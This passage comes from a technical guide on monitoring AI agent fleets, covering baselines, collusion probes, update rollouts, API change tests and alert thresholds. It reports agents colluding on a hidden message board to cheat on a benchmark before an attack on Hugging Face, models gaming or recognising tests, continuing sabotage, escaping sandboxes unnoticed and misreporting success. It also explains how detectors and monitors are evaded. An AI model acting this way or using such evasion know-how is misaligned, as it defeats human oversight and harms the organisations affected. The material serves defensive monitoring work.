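None of these alerts came during the main attack on Hugging Face, from July 11 to 13. After the July 5 alert, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research runs, but agents set up another message board on July 8. Responders had identified the earlier board on June 27, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood that it existed or why it mattered.

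The incident involved both a common cause and coordination between agents. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Many agents therefore had the same reason to look for a shortcut before they had any contact with each other.

Once the agents were in contact, they divided up the work. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. When Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An impossible task could explain why an agent tried to cheat, but not why it would sacrifice its own score for the group.

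### What each comparison might have detected

The published investigations did not test behavioural baselines, so what these would have detected is a matter of inference.

| Comparison | What it would probably have detected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own history | Very little | Each agent was a new run with no history |
| Earlier runs of the same model | More writing to the repository than before, if the reference predated the first notes | A later reference would have treated the notes as normal |
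| All other agents on the same day | The board's users, who averaged nearly 60 messages and files each while most agents sent none | Agents using the board would have looked normal next to one another |
| Total use of the repository | A rise in traffic before it failed on July 4 | Heavy use can have harmless causes |
| Shared contacts | Agents reading what supposedly isolated agents had written | The logs would have to identify each run |
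| A fixed limit on contact | The first note | Somebody would have had to set the limit beforehand |

The result of a fleet comparison would have depended heavily on the choice of peers. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. If each agent had been compared only with the others in this group, the few that stayed out would have looked unusual.

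A count of messages might also have missed the most important change. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. A CUSUM of the message count would have stayed near zero during that rise. Detecting it would have required a separate count of serious messages, and a person or a model would have had to read the messages to identify the serious ones.

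The shared credential would have made it harder to tell which agent did what, but the repository's traffic could still have shown a rise in total activity on the shared account. A contact map would have been useful without a learned baseline, because isolated agents are expected to have no contact with each other. Within a few hours of the first message on the July board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages, more than two days before the attack began.

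OpenAI has since expanded a different kind of monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning along with their actions. OpenAI says the current version, had it been running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for and gives no false-alarm rate. Confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was also outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation.

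An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On June 27, responders correctly identified the message board but let the test continue. OpenAI's new procedure addresses this too. Its staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### How well collusion monitors work

Some researchers report nearly perfect results from monitors built to detect secret collusion. These monitors use *probes*, small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity while it writes. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that much of this success comes from how the researchers tested the monitors.

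Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. In 1,000 episodes, some members received a secret instruction to steer the vote towards the option the evidence did not support. Another 1,900 episodes contained no collusion but often resembled it. In some of these, agents coordinated for honest reasons, and in others, agents received the colluders' secret instruction but refused it. The researchers repeated the main tests on 1,476 episodes in which agents reviewed changes to computer code.

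The refusals showed that two detectors based on earlier published work were mostly detecting whether an agent had received the instruction, whatever it then decided. A probe built with one published method could not tell colluders from refusers, with an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. A reconstruction of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. The researchers' own best probe separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

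Timing also inflated the results. A rule that checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUC of 0.99, but it was useless before the vote, when the operator could still have prevented the outcome.

A monitor that reads only the public discussion often sees no sign of collusion, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. The best monitor the researchers could build from members' public positions caught 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, most of the attempts that left no public sign failed, and they made up only 19% of the successful ones.

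Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe to detect the decision itself, using agents that had all received the same instruction and could choose whether to join. The probe reached an AUC of 0.91 on the committee task but caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. More examples did not improve it.

They also tested a way to name the colluders without knowing how many there are. A *scan statistic* looks for the group whose average score is furthest above everyone else's, with an allowance for the group's size:

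score = (group's average − others' average) ÷ √(1 ÷ group size + 1 ÷ number of others)

The best candidate group of any given size consists of the highest-scoring agents, so the search is fast. The method identified exactly the colluding agents, though mainly because the probe had detected which agents held the instruction. An operator could apply the same statistic to scores that compare each agent with its own history. In a fleet of 1,000, the search would always find some high-scoring group, so the operator has to set the alert level by running the same search on ordinary days.

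The study used models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones, and nearly all the colluding agents had been told to collude. Mohsin and Rahman also applied their probe to another team's examples of agents that had begun to collude openly without being told to. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, while a simple classifier that counted words reached 0.89. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also discussed their plans openly on their board, so reading messages may work better there than the committee results suggest. An operator that relies on a supplier's model usually can't use probes, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

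Operators can use the study's design to test monitors that rely only on traces. The test should include agents that share a channel for legitimate reasons and agents that receive a malicious message but ignore it. Otherwise, a monitor may score well just by detecting contact between agents.

### Monitoring across organisations

Hugging Face, the target of the same attack, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its data was safe. Each company had held part of the evidence for days before they connected their investigations on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its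 own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's repository server.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain why such gaps are likely to become more common. They distinguish three settings by how much authority anyone has over all the agents. Inside one organisation, the operator can monitor and stop every agent. On a platform that several organisations share, each controls only its own agents, and monitoring depends on rules they have agreed. On the open internet there is no central authority, and some failures are beyond any single organisation's control.

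On a shared platform, the members could agree to give one body the records it needs to build a contact map across all their agents. On the open internet, companies could more realistically exchange lists of stolen credentials and suspicious accounts as soon as an investigation begins. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched these details only after the attack was over.

Idowu and colleagues describe screening methods for rigged bids that remain useful when only some of the bidders collude, and others that were trained on cases from one country and worked in another. Organisations might therefore be able to share detection methods without sharing all their logs. But competition authorities have learned to limit what they publish, because detailed market data can help colluding firms check that their partners are keeping to the agreement. Agents that can read a shared monitoring feed could also use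 it to coordinate.

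## Handling model updates and other planned changes

A model update can change a whole fleet's behaviour overnight without any coordination between agents, and so can new instructions, tools or shared documents. After each change, the operator has to work out how it affected the agents' behaviour, then decide whether the old baselines still apply.

### Why an update breaks both comparisons

Suppose a new model raises every agent's rate of outbound writes in the invented fleet by two of that agent's standard deviations, or 2 writes per 100 tasks. A reading one standard deviation above an agent's new average now crosses its old alert level. This happens on 16% of days, so about 160 of the 1,000 agents trigger alerts on the first day, compared with one or two normally. If the reference stays frozen, about 70% of the fleet will trigger at least one alert within a week. An agent that an attacker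 took over on the day of the update would be hard to find among them.

As in the end-of-quarter rush, comparing agents with one another on the same day shows nothing unusual, because the fleet average rises along with the individual agents, from 10 to 12. A fleet threshold based on the previous month does little better. It produces about six alerts, nearly all from agents like B whose levels were already high.

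The average of all the own-history scores reveals the shift, because it rises from 0 to 2, a jump of more than 60 standard errors. But a busy week could also raise that average, so the operator doesn't know how much of the increase came from the update.

### Updating a random part of the fleet first

The first step in handling a planned change is to record it as an event, with the exact date and time, the agents affected, the person who approved it and the effect they expected. AWS recommends showing such events next to anomalies on a dashboard, which speeds up the search for a cause. Timing alone is weak evidence that the change caused an anomaly, since the workload may have changed on the same day. To find out whether it did, the operator can keep some agents on the old version for a while and compare them with the updated ones.

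The operator then updates 100 agents, chosen at random within each role, and compares them with the other 900 over the same days. The table shows average writes per 100 tasks.

| Group | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 updated agents | 10.3 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| 900 agents not yet updated | 9.9 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| Difference between groups | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The updated agents rose by 3.0, but agents still on the old version rose by 1.0, probably because of a heavier workload. The updated group was also 0.4 higher to begin with. *Difference-in-differences* removes both:

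effect of update = change in updated group − change in other group = 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0

If agents vary independently from day to day, this estimate has a standard error of 0.06. Comparing the two groups only after the update would give a standard error of 0.42, because the agents' usual levels differ so much. In the fleet of research agents, which resemble one another but vary widely from day to day, subtracting the earlier difference slightly increases the standard error, from 0.19 to 0.23.

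The method assumes that without the update, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Random selection makes this likely. If the operator had updated the finance department first, changes caused by the end of a quarter could have looked like effects of the new model. The operator can check the assumption by running the same calculation on two weeks from before the update, when the result should be close to zero.

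Updated agents can also affect those still on the old version. If the updated agents pass more complaints to the others, the others will make more writes too, and the calculation will understate the update's effect. When agents share work, it is safer to choose whole teams at random for the update.

During the rollout, the monitor should compare updated agents with other updated agents. Otherwise, in a role whose agents average 6 writes with a standard deviation of 1.2, about 9% of the updated agents would exceed their peers' limit each day just because they had the new model.

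An average can hide rare but serious actions. If each of the 100 agents handles 600 tasks a day, the trial covers 420,000 tasks in a week. If none includes a forbidden payment, the operator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 140,000. At that rate, the full fleet could still make four forbidden payments a day, so fixed limits have to stay in force throughout.

### Accepting the new behaviour as the baseline

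Once the operator knows the size of the effect, someone has to read traces from both groups to decide whether it is acceptable. Two extra writes per 100 tasks may be welcome if the agents now confirm every refund by email, but not if they are copying customer records to a new folder. If the change is unacceptable, only a tenth of the fleet has to return to the old version.

If the answer is yes, the operator doesn't need to discard the agents' histories. Agent A's expected level rises from 6 writes per 100 tasks to 8, and its alert level rises from 9 to 11. If somebody hijacked A on the day of the update and its writes jumped to 12 per 100 tasks, it would still trigger an alert.

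An update may not affect every agent equally. Chance alone gives the agents' week-to-week changes a standard deviation of about 0.53. If the changes in the updated group have a standard deviation of 1, the update's true effect varies between agents with a standard deviation of √(1² − 0.53²), or about 0.85. Allowing for this variation raises A's alert level to 11.9 until there is enough new data to estimate A's own level.

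A monitor that resets its baselines automatically would learn 12 as the normal level for A, the hijacked agent, and would also treat anything else that went wrong that week as normal. An attacker who knew the update schedule could exploit this. Frequent resets also leave little time for monitoring. If each reset requires 30 days of learning and the company updates its agents monthly, the own-history monitor never finishes learning.

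The rolling baselines that AWS recommends absorb any lasting change, including an update, so the operator still needs the original frozen reference. That reference also shows how small approved changes add up. Suppose each monthly update adds 0.4 writes per 100 tasks. Every reviewer can reasonably call that trivial, but after a year Agent A has gone from 6 writes per 100 tasks to 10.8. The operator can also keep a list of accepted effects and require a fuller review when they total 2 writes per 100 tasks, which here happens at the fifth update.

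### Changes that the provider does not announce

An operator that rents a model from a provider may not know when the model has changed. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to changes in ChatGPT's behaviour, but they compared versions that were labelled as different. Later research has focused on models that are supposed to stay the same.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking for a model change as a *two-sample test*, a test of whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. The user sends the same prompts to a trusted reference and to the provider's *endpoint*, the address that receives requests for a model. If the provider keeps the weights private, the reference can be responses the user saved earlier from the same endpoint.

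Models give varied answers to the same prompt, so the test can't simply look for differences. Instead, it counts the positions at which two responses have the same character or token (a word or part of a word) and calculates:

distance = average matches within sample 1 + average matches within sample 2 − 2 × average matches between samples

Suppose two responses from the reference sample match at 12 positions on average, two from the new sample match at 14, and one from each sample match at only 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6, but it would be close to zero if the model hadn't changed. To judge whether 6 is large, the user can shuffle the responses between the two samples many times and count how often the distance is at least 6.

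With 25 prompts and about 10 responses to each, the test caught a median of 77% of altered models at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included watermarking and *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some were about as far from the original as a completely different model. Each audit cost less than $1, but repeating it every hour for many endpoints would be expensive.

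Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made the test much cheaper in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares their averages over several requests. On 290 slightly altered models, the test reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the test by Gao and colleagues. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year instead of $146.

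The study used this method to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two of the companies contacted declined to share details and two didn't reply. The method also works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter did so.

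*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses "border inputs", short prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With sampling randomness set to its minimum, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. The monitor finds these prompts by sending many candidates three times each and keeping those that get different answers. At each check, it sends five of these prompts three times each. If the ties were still exact, all five would each get three identical answers in only about one in 1,000 checks.

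They monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog corroborated one of these changes, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

Some faults affect only part of the traffic. The same paper cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. Three samples per prompt could easily miss such a fault. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that can detect, with a few hundred requests, when a provider substitutes another model for 10% of requests. The test tolerates legitimate differences in how providers run the same model, and its false alarm rate stayed within the intended limit on all 26 unaltered endpoints tested. It has to score the responses locally, so it is best suited to models with public weights.

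*You've Changed* (2025) points out that a model may change while the user is still collecting responses, which mixes the two versions in one sample. Collecting each sample quickly makes this less likely. A passed test applies only to the prompts it used. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test by Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that passing does not certify that a reseller is serving the right model.

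These tests are much more sensitive to model changes than an agent's daily counts are, but they don't show whether a change matters for the agent's work. An operator can run one every day and record any change it detects as a dated event. Agents that use another supplier's model can serve as the comparison group for difference-in-differences. The operator didn't assign agents to these groups at random, so the check on earlier weeks is more important.

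### Comparing versions on test tasks

Before releasing the new version, the operator can also give both versions the same set of test tasks, so that a busy week or a different mix of customers can't explain any difference between them. The set can include situations that rarely arise in live work, such as finding another team's password. AISI compared several Claude models this way, testing whether they would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

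The national cyber agencies' warning about test results also applies here. Apollo Research (2026) adds that a model that can deceive and recognise tests may try to appear harmless in them. Even without deception, an update can look safer than it is if the new version is better at recognising tests.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that shows how large this effect can be. The experiment measured how often two versions of Claude Fable cheated on a task designed to tempt them, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark.

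| Version | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement | 23 points | 46 points |

Adding one sentence to the prompt doubled the apparent benefit of the update. The post describes its results as very tentative, and they come from one artificial task, but an operator could repeat the experiment on its own test tasks. If the added sentence changes the new version's behaviour much more than the old version's, the test scores are a poor guide to how the versions compare in live work.

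Anthropic's audits suggest that its models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct comparisons between versions for this awareness.

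AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) describes a wider weakening of several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the findings include models that sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

Operators can make test tasks harder to recognise as tests by building them from real traces, with the same instructions, tools and file names as in live work. They can also give the new version copies of today's tasks while a gateway blocks its outbound writes and returns realistic replies. The most useful check is to compare the test results with those from the staged rollout. If the new version breaks a rule half as often as the old one in tests but equally often in live work, the operator should trust the live result.

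An update can also make the monitor less effective. In one of AISI's experiments, researchers had models try to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can do, while a monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. A fall in alerts after an update may therefore mean that the monitor is missing more. Before accepting a new version, the operator should have it attempt a stored set of known problems in a sandbox and count how many the monitor still catches.

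## Setting alert levels and testing the monitor

Staff have to investigate every alert, so an operator should first work out how many they can review in a day. It can then choose alert levels that produce about that many, and test how many real problems the monitor still catches.

### How many alerts are real

In the running example, suppose the company checks 20 measures a day for each of its 1,000 agents. If the alert limit is three standard deviations, a healthy agent's reading crosses it by chance about once in 740 times, so 20,000 readings produce about 27 false alarms a day. If one agent a day is truly misbehaving and the monitor catches it 80% of the time, 0.8 ÷ 27.8, or about 3%, of the alerts are real.

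That share is the monitor's *precision*. It depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of cases that involve a real problem:

precision = base rate × detection rate ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Here a case is an *agent-day*, one agent's activity on one day. The base rate is 1 in 1,000, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 2.7%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this formula to a small computer network that produces a million audit records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If 1 in 1,000 harmless records raises an alarm, only 2% of alarms are real, even when the detector catches every intrusion. If 1 in 100,000 does, two thirds are real, and 58% are still real when the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends far more on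 the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. Axelsson also cites research on control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false.

A monitor can look good in a test because problems are common in the test. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model that judged agents' traces caught 95% of rogue agents and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Rogue agents produced 8.1% of the traces, so 60% of the monitor's alerts were real. At the invented fleet's base rate of 1 in 1,000, under 2% of its alerts would be real.

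### Choosing a level to fit the budget

Raising the alert level slightly removes many false alarms. The table assumes that each problem raises one measure by 3.84 standard deviations, an increase that an alert level of 3 standard deviations detects 80% of the time.

| False alarms a day | Alert level | Problems caught | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3.0 | 80% | 3% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 71% | 7% |
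| 5 | 3.5 | 64% | 11% |
| 1 | 3.9 | 48% | 32% |

Extreme readings are more common in real behaviour than a normal distribution predicts, so the operator should set the alert level from past readings. A month of ordinary days contains 600,000 readings. To allow 10 false alarms a day, the operator would choose the level that 300 of those readings exceeded. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) also sets levels from harmless traces alone, so the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on how common misuse is.

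The same paper points out that some monitors can't meet a small false-alarm budget at any alert level. If 2% of healthy agent-days receive the highest possible score, every level that flags anything gives at least 20 false alarms a day. Sharif's draft standard could have this problem, because it scores every deviation above the baseline maximum as 1.

A budget also becomes harder to meet as the fleet grows. If the company had 10,000 agents but could still review only 10 false alarms a day, the alert level would have to rise to 3.9, and the monitor would catch 48% of problems instead of 71%. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a similar loss in a simulated company network of people, computers and services. When the network was ten times larger and the budget stayed at 10 false alarms a day, the share of attacks caught fell by half.

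### Limiting the share of false alerts

Instead of limiting the number of false alarms, the operator can limit the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged cases that are false. (A day without flags counts as zero.) The usual method is one that the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. As in higher criticism, the monitor sorts the readings' p-values from smallest to largest. It then gives each one a limit:

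limit = rank × chosen rate ÷ number of readings

The monitor finds the last p-value that is no higher than its limit, and flags that reading and every reading ranked before it. The table shows the five smallest p-values for one measure across 1,000 agents, with a chosen rate of 20%. All the later p-values are above their limits.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | Yes |
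| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00055 | 0.0006 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 | No |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 0.0010 | No |

The second reading is above its own limit, but the monitor flags it because the third is below its limit. If the readings vary independently and the p-values are accurate, on average no more than a fifth of flags will be false.

The method works best when many agents misbehave at once, because many small p-values loosen the limits. It is strict when problems are rare. With 20,000 readings and one misbehaving agent, the first limit is 0.00001, which corresponds to an alert level of about 4.3. The monitor would then catch only about a third of the problems in the earlier table. To estimate such a small p-value from past data, the operator needs at least 100,000 healthy readings of a measure. One agent would take more than 270 years to produce that many, but the operator could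 get them in 100 days by pooling the own-history z-scores of 1,000 agents.

### Which agents cause the false alarms

For a single measure, own-history limits and the fleet threshold give about the same number of false alarms in the invented fleet. Own-history limits spread the false alarms evenly across healthy agents, but the fleet threshold concentrates them on a few agents like B, which has 11 a month. Reviewers who have dismissed B's alerts all month will probably dismiss the next one too, even if somebody has hijacked B.

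Barman and colleagues found the same unevenness among employees' computers. They argue that a company should aim for the same false-alarm rate on every computer, which is impossible if every computer has the same limit. However, several system administrators preferred a single limit because it made compliance easier to check and alarms easier to interpret. As a compromise, the researchers sorted the computers into a few groups, each with its own limit. In preliminary tests, this gave most of the benefit of individual limits. An agent's role would be a natural basis for such groups.

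Some agents can do more damage than others, so equal false-alarm rates aren't always the best choice. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that an overall false-alarm limit doesn't guarantee the same limit within each group, and that an operator could set a separate limit for each group. If 50 of the 1,000 agents can send payments, the company might reserve 4 of its 10 daily false alarms for them. Their alert level would fall from 3.3 to about 2.7, while the other agents' level would rise only to 3.4.

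### What standard tests hide

A test needs realistic conditions as well as a sensible alert level. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormal agents, including TraceAegis. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. None varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second source.

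The researchers then trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces from email, banking, web, coding and medical work. In the attacked traces, an agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in a tool's reply. The researchers set each trained detector's alert level to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, using its own decision rule. This monitor from Meta uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. The table shows the results if 2% of sessions were attacks. AUROC is another name for AUC, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

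| What the detector uses | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as the number of calls | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5% |
| General behaviour and which tools the agent called | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| General behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck, with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7% |
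| All the words in the trace | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | At least 77% |

The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 has a precision of 7.6%. In 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, it would catch about 15 of the attacks and flag 188 harmless sessions. Its precision would rise to 12% if the harmless sessions were all routine and fall to 4% if they all resembled attacks.

The word-based detector's near-perfect result is misleading. The term "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training traces but only 5% of the attacked ones, so the detector could tell them apart by differences in how they were generated.

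Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on unfamiliar tools by hiding a growing share of the tool names the detectors had learned in training. This reversed the detectors' ranking.

| Tools the detector recognises | AUROC, behaviour only | AUROC, behaviour and tools | AUROC, behaviour and order of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| None | 0.830 | 0.787 | 0.674 |

The detectors' ranking changed when they recognised about half of the tools. The detector that had been the best of the three also began to flag 74% of harmless sessions, up from 4.5%. This happened mainly because its training had never included an unknown tool, so its response to one was arbitrary. When the researchers randomly hid tools during training as well, its AUROC with no familiar tools rose to 0.794, and it wrongly flagged no more than 7% of sessions. An operator could cause the same failure by renaming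 its tools in an update.

The trained detectors also failed on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which shares only 7 of its 67 tools with AgentDrift. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same kinds of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when the researchers trained them on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, which needs no training on either benchmark, scored 0.93. But at a 2% attack rate, its precision on AgentDojo was only 10% with Llama 3.3 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, its precision with Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 5%.

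### Using a baseline on another fleet

These results suggest that a baseline from one fleet may not work on another. If a second company's agents averaged 14 writes per 100 tasks instead of 10, with the same spread, the invented fleet's threshold of 22.4 would give about 21 false alarms a day instead of one or two. The second company could raise the threshold until the number of alerts was manageable, but that wouldn't help if the measures no longer separated good behaviour from bad.

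Abbasi and colleagues found that the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 50–72% of harmless sessions in fields of work missing from the training data. Resetting its alert level with 200 unlabelled local traces lowered this to 22–31%, but changing the alert level can't improve how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless sessions. A company that buys a monitor with a ready-made baseline should therefore recalculate the averages and spreads from its own agents' data and test whether the measures still reveal problems.

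The study doesn't compare own-history baselines with fleet baselines. Its trained detectors learned from labelled attacks and scored each session separately, without using the agent's earlier sessions. An own-history baseline adapts to its fleet by design, but this study doesn't show how much that helps.

The study has other limits. AgentDrift is synthetic, and AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless traces, from models released in 2024 and early 2025. The main tests assumed an attacker who did not try to evade detection. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the share of attacks the same detector caught fell from 77% to 3%, because it had learned to treat short tool replies as suspicious. Operators should be wary of any measure that an attacker can change so easily.

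### Staged review

If reading every trace closely would take too many resources, the operator can use *staged review*. A lightweight statistical screen checks every trace, and a language model or a person reads only those it flags.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which entered private preview in September 2026, has three layers, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. The first uses statistical models and small machine-learning models to look for outliers. The second examines the flagged sessions and explains its verdict, and the third inspects individual tool calls and their details. The analysis runs separately from the agents so that it doesn't slow them down. Customers have to record the content of prompts and replies, and these fuller logs bring privacy risks.

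*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an inventory agent that lists 100 items at a time until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This pattern is unusual, even though the agent may cause no errors and break no explicit rule. A closer reading could show whether the user had a good reason to ask for the catalogue.

In its overview, Google does not say whether the first layer compares an agent with its own history, with other agents or with both. It also gives no alert levels, error rates or figure for the share of sessions that go on to the second layer. A customer therefore can't tell from the overview whether the system would detect slow drift.

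Google has published a result for one later addition, a detector for wasteful use of text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*, reports that the detector raised the share of deliberate misuse caught in simulated legal reviews from 29% to 76%, with no extra false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. The improvement is large, but the test covered only one kind of work and one kind of misuse.

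The second stage can also discard real problems. In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it received but also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. Suppose the company in the running example sets its screen at 2.5 standard deviations, which catches 91% of problems and raises about 124 false alarms a day. Adding a model with Canale's error rates would reduce the false alarms to about 12 a day, but the share of problems caught would fall to 51–63%. A limit of 3.2 standard deviations without a model would also give about 12 false alarms a day and would catch 73% of problems. In this example, the model is worth using only if it keeps at least 80% of the real problems the screen catches.

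Canale's remedy was a fixed rule that sends the highest-risk alerts straight to people, so the model can't close them. The complete system, with Google's Gemini 4 as the reader, detected 61% of attacks with about 6 false alarms a day. It detected only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had held back from tuning.

Language models are sometimes worse judges than simpler methods. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for agents that reported success on tasks they had failed. With 10% of traces flagged for review, a cheap text classifier found 72% of these false successes, though half of its flags were false. The best language-model judge, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13%. But in *StepShield*, the language model was far better than a set of fixed patterns, which wrongly flagged 78% of harmless traces. Operators therefore have to test each stage on the problems they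 care about.

Reading a random sample of unflagged traces can reveal problems that the screen misses, but it finds them too slowly to measure how many there are. If the screen misses one problem every five days, a reviewer who reads 20 random agent-days a day would find a missed problem about every 250 days. To measure misses, the operator has to insert known problems.

### A test plan

The operator can replay past traces through the monitor as if they were arriving live. With 150 days of traces, the operator could compute baselines from the first 60, set alert levels using the next 30 and test the monitor on the last 60. The levels should then stay fixed, since adjusting them after seeing the results will make the monitor look better than it is. The test days should also include unusual but legitimate work, such as end-of-quarter work. Axelsson suspected that an early US government evaluation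 understated false alarms because its ordinary traffic hardly changed between training and testing.

The first replay uses the traces as they are and measures false alarms. Somebody has to read these alerts, because the past may contain real problems. For the later replays, the operator adds one change at a time to a copy of the same traces. Canale built simulated tests this way, so that any difference in the alerts had to come from the added events. Four changes cover the main cases:

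- **Sudden change:** one agent makes 6 more writes per 100 tasks for 30 days.
- **Slow drift:** one agent's rate rises by 0.05 a day for 60 days.
- **Coordinated shift:** 200 agents across all roles each make 1 more write per 100 tasks for one day.
- **Harmless update:** every agent makes 2 more writes per 100 tasks for a week, and every resulting alert counts as false.

The operator should insert complete tool calls, not just raise the counts, so that the test also covers measures such as destinations and the order of calls. Each insertion should be repeated with different agents and starting dates. If the monitor catches 16 of 20 inserted problems, its true detection rate could be from 56% to 94%. If it catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to 74–85%.

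For each comparison, the operator records the delay from the start of the change to the first alert, the share of changed agents that never trigger one, and the false-alarm rate:

false alarms per 1,000 agent-days = 1,000 × false alarms ÷ agent-days tested

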